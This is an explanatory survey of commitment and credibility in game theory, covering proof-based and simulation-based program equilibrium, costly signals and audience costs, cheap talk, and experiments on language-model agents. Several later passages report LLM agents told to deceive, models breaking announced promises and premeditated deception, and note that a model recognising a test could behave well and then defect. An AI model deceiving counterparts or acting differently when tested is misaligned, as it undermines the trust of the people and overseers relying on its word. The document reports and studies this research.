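Looser checks of a program's text are easy to fool. As Oesterheld remembered it, programs in an early tournament searched their opponents' code for particular words, and the winner contained those words but defected anyway. Later researchers have therefore looked for programs that respond to what the opponent will do, however its code is written.

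### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues analysed a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets another FairBot, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove the sentence "if S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S itself.

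Take two FairBots, possibly written in different programming languages. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. If A has a proof, the second program will find it and cooperate, so B is true.
2. If B has a proof, the first program will find it and cooperate, so A is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of each part. By the first two steps, both parts would then be true.
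4. The proof system can work through these steps itself, because they follow from the two programs' code. It can therefore prove that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "A and B". Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The result depends on what the programs do when they find no proof. Duclaux and colleagues consider a program that seems friendlier than FairBot because it cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the argument above proves that two of these programs defect against each other. When the friendlier program plays a program like FairBot with the same search limit, the friendlier program cooperates and gets 0 because its opponent defects.

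FairBot also passes up easy gains by cooperating with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 3 when defecting would earn 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

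Real programs cannot search for proofs forever, but versions of Löb's theorem exist for proofs of limited length, so two FairBots cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues have now checked much of this theory in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Some pairings remain unsettled. If an opponent cooperates only because its own search failed, FairBot has to prove that failure within its limit, and nobody knows whether such a proof is always short enough. The greater obstacle in practice is that the opponent may be a large neural network, and Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about what such a program will do may be difficult or impossible.

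### Cooperation by simulation

A program could instead run its opponent's code and copy the result. But if two programs both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that immediately cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies what the opponent does.

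Suppose the probability is 5%. When two such programs meet, the first has a 95% chance of simulating the second, which has a 95% chance of simulating the first, and so on. The chain eventually ends, after 20 runs on average, with a run that cooperates without simulating anything. Each earlier run copies the choice of the run it simulated, so the two programs always cooperate with each other.

An opponent that always defects gets 5 in the 5% of cases where the program cooperates outright and 1 in the rest, for an average of 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2. It would get 3 by always cooperating. Defecting only some of the time also averages less than 3. With these payoffs, always cooperating is the best reply as long as the probability that the program cooperates outright is at most one third.

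Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. In the program game, the earlier rounds take place inside the simulations, so players who meet only once can respond to each other as if they had met before. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the program and a proof-based FairBot, which works on a different principle, also cooperate with each other.

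With a third player, each run of the method starts two more runs in 95% of cases, or 1.9 on average, so the number of simulations keeps growing. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines in advance how deep the simulations go. Their programs can then support any achievable payoffs that leave every player strictly above its minimum. They also prove that without shared random numbers, no method based on simulation can reach everything that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

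### Replacing a harmful threat with a harmless one

Readable code makes threats as well as promises credible. Suppose a blackmailer's program demands 40 from a company's program, and its code shows that if the company's program refuses, it will destroy data worth 100 to the company. Destroying the data would cost the blackmailer 5. If the company's program pays 90% of the time, the company loses 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 46 on average, and the blackmailer gains 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 5 = 35.5.

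Now the company creates a worthless dummy file. It instructs its program to treat a threat to delete this file exactly like a threat to the data. The blackmailer's program threatens the file instead, and deleting it also costs the blackmailer 5. The company pays as often as before, so the blackmailer still expects 35.5. But the company no longer loses anything when it refuses, so its average loss falls from 46 to 36.

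Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call a change of this kind a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves someone better off and nobody worse off. This one is safe because it does not require predicting what the programs will do. If the company's program refused half the time, the dummy file would save the company 50 on average instead of 10, and if it never refused, nothing would change. The main assumption is that the programs play two games the same way when the games differ only in the names of the actions.

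However, once the blackmailer threatens only the dummy file, the company has a reason to cheat by refusing every time. A blackmailer that expected this would go back to threatening the data. So the arrangement holds only if the blackmailer can check the company's instructions and be sure the company will not change them.

### Experiments with language models

These programs matter in practice only if artificial agents can understand one another's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 programs for playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds in a row against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84% of the time after they replaced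 every name in the code with random strings. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on another model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other with the payoffs in the table above. Each program could read its opponent's code while it played ten rounds, and afterwards the agents could study that code and write new programs. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents wrote the most programs designed to exploit or mislead, but they did not do much better than their opponents.

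The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match, and later relied on simple strategies, such as tit for tat, that respond to the opponent's earlier moves. This makes the experiment a weak test of program equilibrium, because players who meet for many rounds can sustain cooperation without reading any code. It still shows that models available in 2025 could write programs for such games and adapt them to an opponent.

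In experiments with multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn from rewards by trial and error, Andreas Haupt and colleagues let agents agree to contracts with binding transfers of reward. They proved that if the agents can observe the whole game and have enough contracts to choose from, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them the highest possible total payoff. The agents may still share that total very unequally.

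Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Get It Cooperating*, offered similar contracts to agents based on GPT-4. An agent could propose a penalty for uncooperative behaviour, and if the others agreed, the game's software enforced it. In one case, an agent would have earned $20 by keeping the agreement and $15 by breaking it ($30 less a $15 penalty). Contracts tripled the total payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a game about harvesting apples without exhausting the supply, they raised it by about a third, though over only five runs. The agents did worse when they could also choose their partners and how long a contract lasted. These models seem to have struggled with the extra freedom, which in theory helps ideal players.

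*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, with each model told to maximise its own points. One method was a mediator that plays for anyone who delegates to it, using a plan everyone can read. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator can cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. The incentives are then the same as with two identical programs, but the players don't have to write matching code.

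The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happened when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

| Method | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Records of how partners treated others | 23–32% | not measured |
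| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, each of the four methods can support full cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, at least if players see enough of the past and are likely enough to play again. The differences in the middle column therefore come from how well the models used the methods. The two weakest, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate to the mediator even when doing so would have benefited them. The results in the last column suggest that more capable models would do better, and the six models tested are all older than the leading models of late 2026.

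Contracts did much worse in *GT-HARMBENCH*, by Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), which put models in realistic dilemmas about subjects such as weapons and elections. Across six models, a mediator raised the share of choices that were best for the group by 31 percentage points, while contracts raised it by only 3. In scenarios with the structure of Chicken, contracts increased the share of mutual crashes from 6% to 38%, as models often went straight after reading that the other side was going to swerve.

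Tewolde and colleagues' contracts changed the points that players received, whereas Cobben and colleagues only added a description of a binding agreement to the prompt. Each model was told that the other was bound to swerve, but it was still free to go straight itself. If both had really been bound to swerve, they would not have crashed.

### Is the code shown the code that runs?

The theory assumes that players can see how their opponents will really make decisions. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) state this assumption explicitly in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, where each institution has full visibility into the other's true operating procedures. Oesterheld's example in Filan's interview is a charity that publishes the program it uses to allocate donations. Donors can read the program, but they also need to know that the charity is running it and will not overrule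 its decisions.

Smart contracts come closest to meeting this requirement, since they are programs that the computers on a blockchain run in public. Secure hardware can also sign a record of the program it has loaded, although the other side must trust the hardware. Neither method helps if the program's owner can take the important action outside the program.

Duclaux and colleagues study players who have only partial information about each other's programs. Suppose each player can replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player could then swap a cooperative program for a defecting one without losing the opponent's cooperation. Both players would do so, and cooperation would collapse. More generally, they prove that in any game where both players can always make such hidden changes, players who don't randomise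 over programs can reach only the equilibria of the original game.

Partial information about an opponent's program can be enough for cooperation if it rules out some hidden changes. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight simple programs and varied how much each learned about its opponent. In one case, the programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure of facing an opponent they would want to cooperate with. When the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about which program the opponent was, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that demanded certainty needed complete information to cooperate. The threshold would differ for other programs, but the example shows that a slight loss of transparency can end cooperation altogether.

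Language-model agents are especially hard to read. The code around the model may be short and clear, but the decision comes from billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can yet read its intentions from them reliably. Another player with access to a copy of the model could test it instead. But as Duclaux and colleagues point out, tests reveal only how a program behaves on the inputs tested, and a model that can recognize a test can behave well in it and then defect in the real interaction. The simulation-based programs of Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem because a simulated program cannot tell that it is in a simulation. That would be much harder to guarantee for an agent that reads messages and searches the internet.

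More reliable commitment would not always be an improvement. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists commitment and trust among seven factors that could make interactions between AI agents dangerous. Agents that cannot make credible promises may miss agreements that would benefit everyone. But the ability to commit would also help agents extort others with threats, and an agent that cannot back down may carry out a threat that was a mistake.

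## Signals that are believed because they are costly

A government that demands a strip of territory can say that it is willing to fight, but an unwilling government would say the same, and neither has source code it could publish as proof. A willing government can be more convincing by taking a step from which an unwilling one would lose too much.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out this idea for hiring. Employers can see whether an applicant has a degree, but not how productive they will be. If studying is harder for less productive people, many of them will decide a degree is not worth the effort. Employers can then take a degree as evidence of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful.

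### A signal that only one type can afford

Suppose a challenger demands territory that is worth 10 to it. The challenger knows whether it is resolved, but the target does not. The target will hand over the territory only if it is convinced that the challenger is resolved. Otherwise, the challenger gets nothing. Before the target decides, the challenger can send troops to the border. Each unit it sends lowers the payoff of a resolved challenger by 3 and that of an unresolved one by 6, because troop movements risk war and the unresolved type has more to fear from a war.

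Suppose the target concedes only to challengers that send at least s units. An unresolved challenger that sends s units gets 10 − 6s, so it stays at home if s is greater than 5/3. A resolved one gets 10 − 3s, so it sends the troops if s is less than 10/3. Any s between 5/3 and 10/3 therefore separates the types. If the target requires two units, for instance, a resolved challenger sends them and gets 4, while an unresolved one would get −2 and so stays at home. The rule also makes sense for the target, because only resolved challengers meet it.

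The range exists only because the signal costs the resolved type less. If a unit cost both types 6, any level worth sending for one would be worth sending for the other. A difference in how much they value the prize can also separate the types, because what matters is the signal's cost relative to that value. Suppose a unit costs both types 4, but the territory is worth 16 to a resolved challenger and 8 to an unresolved one. Levels between 2 and 4 then separate them.

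A government that wants to look peaceful needs a signal that an aggressor would lose more by sending. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) treats reassurance, in which states try to show that their goals are compatible, as a separate problem from coercion.

If the target demands too few troops before conceding, an unresolved challenger can gain by bluffing. It gains 4 if it can win the territory by sending one unit. Suppose the target concedes when it believes the chance that a challenger is resolved is at least 80%. If 90% of challengers are resolved, both types can send one unit in a pooling equilibrium, where the target learns nothing from the troops but concedes anyway. If only half are resolved, conceding to everyone who sends a unit would be a mistake, and the target has to refuse some of the time to limit bluffing.

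A signal can reduce the risk of war even when its cost is too low to stop all bluffing. In an example in Slantchev's lecture notes, victory is worth 10 to a challenger and backing down is worth −10, and escalating costs a tough challenger 5. If escalating costs a weak challenger 11, no weak challenger escalates, because even certain victory would leave it with −1. If it costs a weak challenger 7, as many bluff as when escalation is free. But a bluffer now gets 3 if it succeeds and −17 if it fails, so the target needs to resist only 15% of the time to deter further bluffs, instead of 50%. In this example war breaks out only when the target resists a tough challenger, so the risk of war is 70% lower than when escalation is free.

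### Too many equilibria

The argument does not determine which troop level between 5/3 and 10/3 the target will require. According to the London School of Economics lecture notes *Signaling and Screening* (2009), Spence's condition on costs yields infinitely many equilibria that reveal the types perfectly. They all give the target the same information, so any troops beyond 5/3 are wasted. A resolved challenger keeps almost 5 at the bottom of the range and almost nothing at the top.

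Game theorists have tried to narrow down the possible signal levels by asking who could gain from an unexpected signal. Suppose everyone expects resolved challengers to send three units, and one sends two. An unresolved challenger would lose by sending two even if the target conceded, so the target should conclude that the sender is resolved. The same reasoning undermines every level except the lowest one that separates resolved from unresolved challengers. But it requires the target to make a demanding inference, and a government that has come to expect three units might easily take two as a sign of weakness.

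Separation can leave resolved challengers worse off than if no signals were available. If 90% of challengers are resolved, the target would concede to all challengers without seeing any troops, and each would get the full 10. Once the target takes the absence of troops as evidence of weakness, a resolved challenger has to give up at least 5 to get the same concession.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

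In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating a cost they incur only if they fail to follow through, such as the embarrassment of abandoning a public threat. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) traces the distinction to Spence, who in 1976 contrasted signals that cost the seller something whatever the buyer does with contracts whose payout depends on how good the product turns out to be. Slantchev's example of a ten-year car warranty resembles tied hands, because it costs the manufacturer little unless the car breaks down.

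Sunk costs can reveal a government's resolve but cannot create it, because the money is gone whether or not the government fights. An unresolved government that has mobilised would still rather back down. Tying hands can change what a government wants to do, as the incumbent's contract with an outsider did in the entry game. In Slantchev's example, a weak challenger gets −12 from a war and −10 from backing down. If a public promise not to back down lowers the payoff from doing so by 6, to −16, the challenger would fight. The target then concedes, because it would lose more by fighting.

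In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Once they have paid for a signal or created a cost of backing down, they don't give way when challenged. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. A leader with tied hands loses nothing if the threat works, whereas sunk costs are lost even then. But if the other side resists, a leader who has only spent money can still withdraw, while one with tied hands has to fight.

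The finding about bluffing differs from Slantchev's example, where weak challengers did bluff by sinking costs, because escalation in that example had only one possible level. If leaders can choose how strong a signal to send, a resolved leader can send one just stronger than a bluffer would find worthwhile, and weaker signals then no longer convince the target. With tied hands, a cost of backing down that is large enough to convince the target also gives the leader a reason to fight, so the threat is no longer a bluff. Both results require the target to draw the right conclusion from the size of the signal.

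The result also assumes that each signal works in only one way. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilisation costs money whatever happens next, but also makes fighting more attractive by raising the chance of winning a war. In a model that includes both effects, bluffing can occur in equilibrium. Fearon recognised that pure examples of sunk costs are rare. President Clinton signalled a willingness to intervene in Haiti through a huge mobilisation, which Fearon thought had also created large costs of backing down.

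Quek argues that there should be four kinds of costly signal, rather than only sunk costs and tied hands. These two differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on carrying out the threat, which gives four possible combinations.

| | Sender pays whatever it does | Cost depends on following through |
|---|---|---|
| Sender pays now | Sunk costs, such as building a base in an ally's country | Reducible costs, which the sender can offset by carrying out the threat |
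| Sender pays later | Installment costs, such as running the base | Tied hands, such as a loss of support after backing down |

Running costs can matter as much as construction costs. Quek estimates that maintaining one NATO nuclear base costs about $260 million a year. But unlike money already spent, future payments can create their own commitment problem, because the sender might stop paying.

In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal made a threat more believable when their cost was high. For sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one. Spence's theory would predict something like this, since a bluffer would also be willing to send a signal whose cost is below the threshold. Reducible costs, however, improved credibility even when they were low.

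### Audience costs

The best-known way for a leader to tie their hands is to make a threat in public. An *audience cost* is what a leader loses at home or among allies by making a public threat and then backing down. Allies may look for other protectors, and enemies may test the country again. Voters can remove a leader who has humiliated the country. Slantchev notes that in an autocracy, the audience that matters may be a small group of generals or security chiefs.

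*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. The domestic penalty for backing down grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. A leader who would never fight therefore has good reason to quit early, and staying in the crisis becomes evidence of resolve. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. If democratic leaders face stronger audiences, democracies should find it easier to make credible threats.

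Audience costs are hard to measure because leaders try to avoid them. Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, describe the conventional view that if the costs were large enough to observe, leaders would foresee them and never back down. The leaders who do back down may then be those who expected not to be punished for it. Comparing their careers with those of other leaders would make audience costs look smaller than they are.

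### Survey experiments

A survey can avoid this problem by assigning the leader's behaviour at random. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) reports experiments of this kind in public opinion surveys. Respondents read about a foreign crisis in which the president either stayed out or threatened force and then backed down. The difference in approval between the two groups is the audience cost. Tomz found audience costs under a wide range of conditions, and they were larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

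This comparison mixes two reactions, because someone who disapproves of an empty threat may object to the broken word or to the threat itself. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated them by adding a president who made a threat and carried it out. The belligerence cost is the difference in approval between this president and one who stayed out, and the inconsistency cost is the difference between this president and one who backed down. On a seven-point scale, an empty threat lowered approval by 1.36 points, of which 0.56 was belligerence cost and 0.80 inconsistency cost. So about two fifths of what earlier studies had counted as punishment for backing down was disapproval of getting involved at all.

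*The Generalizability of IR Experiments* reports a repeat of this experiment in seven democracies in early 2023, with about 3,000 respondents in each. In the table, a negative number means that approval fell.

| | Backing down, compared with staying out | Following through, compared with staying out | Backing down, compared with following through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kertzer and Brutger (US) | −1.36 | −0.56 | −0.80 |
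| US, 2023 | −0.64 | +0.38 | −1.02 |
| Brazil | −0.87 | −0.07 | −0.79 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.42 |
| India | −0.29 | +0.53 | −0.82 |
| Israel | −0.75 | −0.55 | −0.20 |
| Japan | −0.65 | +0.08 | −0.73 |
| Nigeria | −0.52 | +1.44 | −1.96 |
| All seven countries | −0.66 | +0.19 | −0.85 |

Empty threats lowered approval in every country, though on average by only half as much as in the original study. The results in the middle column are much less stable. In the original study, American respondents penalised the president for using force, but in 2023 they rewarded it, perhaps because of the war in Ukraine.

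The last column matters more than the first for a threat's credibility, because once the other side has refused to give way, the leader can only fight or back down. In Israel, a leader who backed down lost 0.75 points compared with one who had stayed out, but only 0.20 compared with one who had used force, so the threat had barely committed the leader to fighting. In Nigeria, a leader who backed down lost a modest 0.52 points on the first comparison and a very large 1.96 on the last.

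Attitudes to force explain some of this variation. In estimates from all seven countries, the most dovish respondents lowered their approval by about 0.5 points when a leader followed through instead of staying out, while the most hawkish raised theirs by about 0.9. Hawks also punished backing down about three times as heavily as doves did. A dovish public may therefore penalise a leader for making a threat while adding little to its credibility. A penalty for making the threat at all works like a sunk cost, so a public threat is not purely a tied-hands signal.

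Party loyalty seems to affect audience costs less than one might expect. *Is There a Trump Effect?* describes an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition in which Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Donald Trump for an empty threat.

Researchers disagree about why people disapprove of leaders who back out of threats. The traditional explanation is that voters care about their country's reputation. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) argues that people dislike inconsistent politicians, so a story about a president who breaks a promise will lower approval whether or not it concerns foreign policy. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) adds that the stories in earlier surveys also made the leader look incompetent. *Backing Out or Backing In* supports the idea of a general dislike of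 inconsistency. It found that presidents also lost support when they entered a conflict after promising to stay out, though less than when they backed out of a threat.

Voters' motive for punishing a leader who backs down may not matter for tying hands, since a leader who fears losing votes has a reason to follow through either way. The motive matters more if the leader can justify backing down, because voters who object only to incompetence might forgive a retreat that the leader can present as a wise response to new information.

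A larger gap, which Trager points out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, is that Tomz showed audience costs exist but did not compare them with the political cost of going to war. Suppose 60% of voters would approve of a president who stayed out, 45% of one who backed down and 35% of one who fought a costly war. The audience cost is then 15 points, but a president who cares about approval would still back down. Trager's survey experiments therefore measured approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war.

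### Audience costs in real crises

Historical research supports the theory less than the surveys do. In 2011, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They concluded that leaders think it unwise to make threats that commit them unambiguously, and that the public cares more about the policy itself than about whether it matches what the leader said. People may also care about national honour even when nobody has made an explicit threat. Authoritarian governments threatened by democracies do not seem to reason about audience costs as the theory assumes. In the few cases where audience costs played even a secondary part, the public was already hawkish. A year later, the historian Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen great-power crises and reached a similar conclusion. *Audience cost* summarises his study as finding no evidence of the mechanism.

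Few leaders have been punished for abandoning threats, but that is weak evidence against audience costs, because leaders who fear punishment avoid it. The evidence about how leaders and their opponents reasoned is stronger, because a signal works only if the other side notices it and understands that the leader would be punished for backing down. Leaders' preference for vague threats is more ambiguous. It could mean that they take audience costs seriously enough to avoid them, but then they also give up the signal that, according to Fearon's theory, they should want.

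Because there are few punished leaders to study, Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco fitted a model of strategic behaviour to records of international disputes. They used it to estimate each country's audience costs, including costs that leaders had avoided, although the estimates depend on how good the model is. They found that higher audience costs make a country more likely to start disputes, because it can expect its opponent to back down, but also discourage other countries from starting disputes with it. On balance, higher audience costs everywhere would lead to more peace. A free press, rules for removing the leader and historical rivalries all affected the estimates, so the difference between democracy and autocracy only partly explains audience costs.

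*Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) rejects the wider idea that states tie their hands at all. Reiter argues that leaders prefer flexible commitments because they fear being dragged into the wrong war, which could be catastrophic in the nuclear age. In Fearon's model, tying hands raises the risk of war but still benefits leaders on average. The disagreement is therefore partly about how bad such a war would be and partly about how well leaders can predict which threats they will want to carry out.

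One device Reiter examines is giving a computer the authority to start a war. The usual example is the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, which on the standard account was meant to make nuclear retaliation credible by taking human judgement out of the decision. Such a machine would make threats credible even from a weak challenger, who would rather back down when the moment comes. It would also remove the chance to stop a war that began with a false alarm, and Reiter argues that leaders are deeply reluctant to give up that control.

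## Promises and announcements that cost nothing

A government that masses troops on a border or makes a threat in front of its voters sacrifices or risks something in order to be believed. Most of what players tell one another is cheap talk, which involves no such sacrifice or risk. In a border crisis, cheap talk should achieve nothing, because a challenger would say whatever makes the target more likely to concede, whether or not it was willing to fight. Cheap talk can inform a listener only if speakers with different private information want different responses.

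### How much a biased adviser can reveal

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much cheap talk can convey when two players' interests partly overlap. Suppose a field commander knows how many troops a sector needs, while headquarters knows only that the number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1,000. Headquarters wants to send exactly the number needed, but the commander always wants 100 more. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the number sent and the number it wants.

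Exact reports cannot work. If headquarters believed them, a commander who needed 0.5 would report 0.6. Once headquarters learned to subtract 0.1, the commander would add 0.2.

A vaguer report can work. The commander says "small" if the need is below 0.3 and "large" if it is above. Headquarters then sends the average of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "small" and 0.65 for "large". A commander who needs 0.25 would like 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, and so truthfully says "small". The cutoff has to be 0.3 because a commander who needs exactly that much would like 0.4, halfway between the two responses, and is indifferent between the two messages.

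The same condition limits the number of messages. At any cut, the commander's preferred number must lie midway between the two responses, so the upper range must be longer than the lower one by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.1, that difference is 0.4. Two ranges of 0.3 and 0.7 fit between 0 and 1. Three ranges would not fit, because even if the first had no length, the other two would need 0.4 and 0.8, which total more than 1. At most two messages can therefore carry information.

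Two messages still cut headquarters' typical error (the square root of its average loss) from about 290 troops with no messages to 175. A bias of 0.05 would allow three messages, and a bias of 0.25 or more would allow no informative talk. There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which headquarters ignores the commander, who therefore has no reason to choose words carefully.

### Wanting to be believed whatever one plans

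The commander used cheap talk to report a fact, but players also use it to announce what they are going to do. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such announcements may not work even when both players want to coordinate. His example was a version of the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch hares alone. The table lists your payoff first.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
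|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| You hunt hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

In a stag hunt, it is a Nash equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and another for both to hunt hare. Hunting stag is risky, because it is worthwhile only if you are at least 87.5% sure that the other hunter will join you. Suppose the other hunter promises to. They want you to believe them even if they plan to hunt hare, because they then get 8 if you hunt stag and only 7 if you hunt hare. Since they would make the promise either way, Aumann concluded that you learn nothing from it about what they will do.

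The usual reply is that if you believe the other hunter's promise, they do better by keeping it, since they then get 9 from the stag and only 8 from hares. This reply doesn't apply to a promise to cooperate in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, because the speaker wants to be believed whatever they plan and does better by defecting even if they are believed.

### Promises between people

People nevertheless keep many promises of that second kind. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006) ran an experiment in which one player decided whether to trust another, who could then keep most of the money or give some up to benefit the first. When the second player could send a free message beforehand, trust and cooperation both became more common. Charness and Dufwenberg attributed this to the guilt people feel when they disappoint expectations they have raised.

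Christoph Vanberg (2008) tested whether people keep promises to avoid disappointing others' expectations or simply because they dislike breaking their word. After the messages, Vanberg gave some players a new partner, who had received a promise from somebody else and did not know about the switch. The new partner's expectations were just as high, but players honoured these inherited promises less often than their own. This suggests that people dislike breaking their own word, which makes a promise from such a person slightly more credible than it looks.

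### Announcements that models did not choose

Language-model agents make promises fluently, but their fluency is little evidence of whether they will keep them. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (April 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models in six one-shot games.

| Game | Rules |
|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Order a cheap or an expensive dish; everyone splits the bill equally |
| El Farol Bar | Staying at home pays 0; going pays 10 if fewer than half go, and −5 otherwise |
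| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteering pays 0; refusing pays 1 if someone else volunteers, and −5 if nobody does |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish; everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds three per player |
| Public Goods | Put 0 to 5 tokens into a pool, which grows by half and is shared equally |
| Weakest Link | Choose effort from 0 to 5; the payoff is three times the lowest effort minus twice your own |

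In the prompt, the researchers told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked for its actual choice. The researchers had assigned every announcement themselves so that they could test all combinations in groups of three to five. Across all the games, the models departed from their announcements 56.6% of the time, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

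An agent can sometimes break an announcement without hurting anyone. Suppose you and two other fishermen share a lake that collapses if the three of you catch more than nine fish. You announced that you would catch two, and the others announced four each. If everyone keeps their word, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything, but if you catch one instead, you all keep your fish. The models took deviations of this kind, which helped the model without hurting the group, in 72.9% of the cases that offered one. They took selfish deviations, which helped the model at the group's expense, in 38.4% of the cases that offered one.

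The headline rate is also a poor measure of lying. In the Diner's Dilemma, ordering the expensive dish always pays more. A player who always ordered it would "break" half of the assigned announcements, because half of them name the cheap dish. In Public Goods, where giving nothing pays best, a player who always gave nothing would break five out of six. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had these rates, 50% and 83%, at every group size. If they had chosen their own announcements, they might have truthfully announced the selfish action. Vanberg's players also felt less bound by promises that somebody else had made.

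Keeping an announcement is not clear evidence of honesty either. Qwen3-30B's actions matched its announcements most often, but in the Weakest Link it missed more than 90% of its chances to gain by breaking an announcement without harming the group. It may just have failed to identify those chances.

### Did the models know they were breaking their word?

Shi and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.1, to score the reasoning behind all 20,428 broken announcements on a five-point scale of awareness. In about half the cases, the reasoning did not mention the announcement. In another 4%, it mentioned the announcement without acknowledging any change, and in 30% it acknowledged the change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering". Only 16% reached the top two levels, where the reasoning openly described a broken promise or treated the announcement as a strategic move.

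Shi and colleagues concluded that most models break promises by pursuing payoffs unreflectively rather than by deliberately deceiving. That conclusion depends on how one counts the neutral cases. If they count as awareness, only four of the nine models were mostly unaware, including three of the smaller ones tested (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-30B). Qwen3-235B reached the top two levels in 40% of its broken announcements and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 34%, compared with 3% for GPT-5-mini. The prompt also asked only for "brief reasoning", so models may have considered things they didn't mention.

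### Comparing plan, announcement and action

In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), the agents chose their own announcements. Groups of five agents, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick, played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan stating what it intended to do and what it would announce. The agents then made their announcements one after another and chose their actions in private. Afterwards they saw the results and rated how much they trusted one another. The study ran each of 126 combinations of game and group 20 times, which gave about 126,000 observations of one agent in one round.

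Each observation contains a planned action, an announced action and an actual one, which makes four patterns possible.

| Announcement matches plan? | Action matches announcement? | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fully honest |
| No | Yes | Planned to deceive, then kept its word |
| Yes | No | Impulsive deviation |
| No | No | Premeditated deception |

The premeditation rate is the share of broken announcements that already differed from the private plan:

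premeditation rate = (action ≠ announcement and announcement ≠ plan) / (action ≠ announcement)

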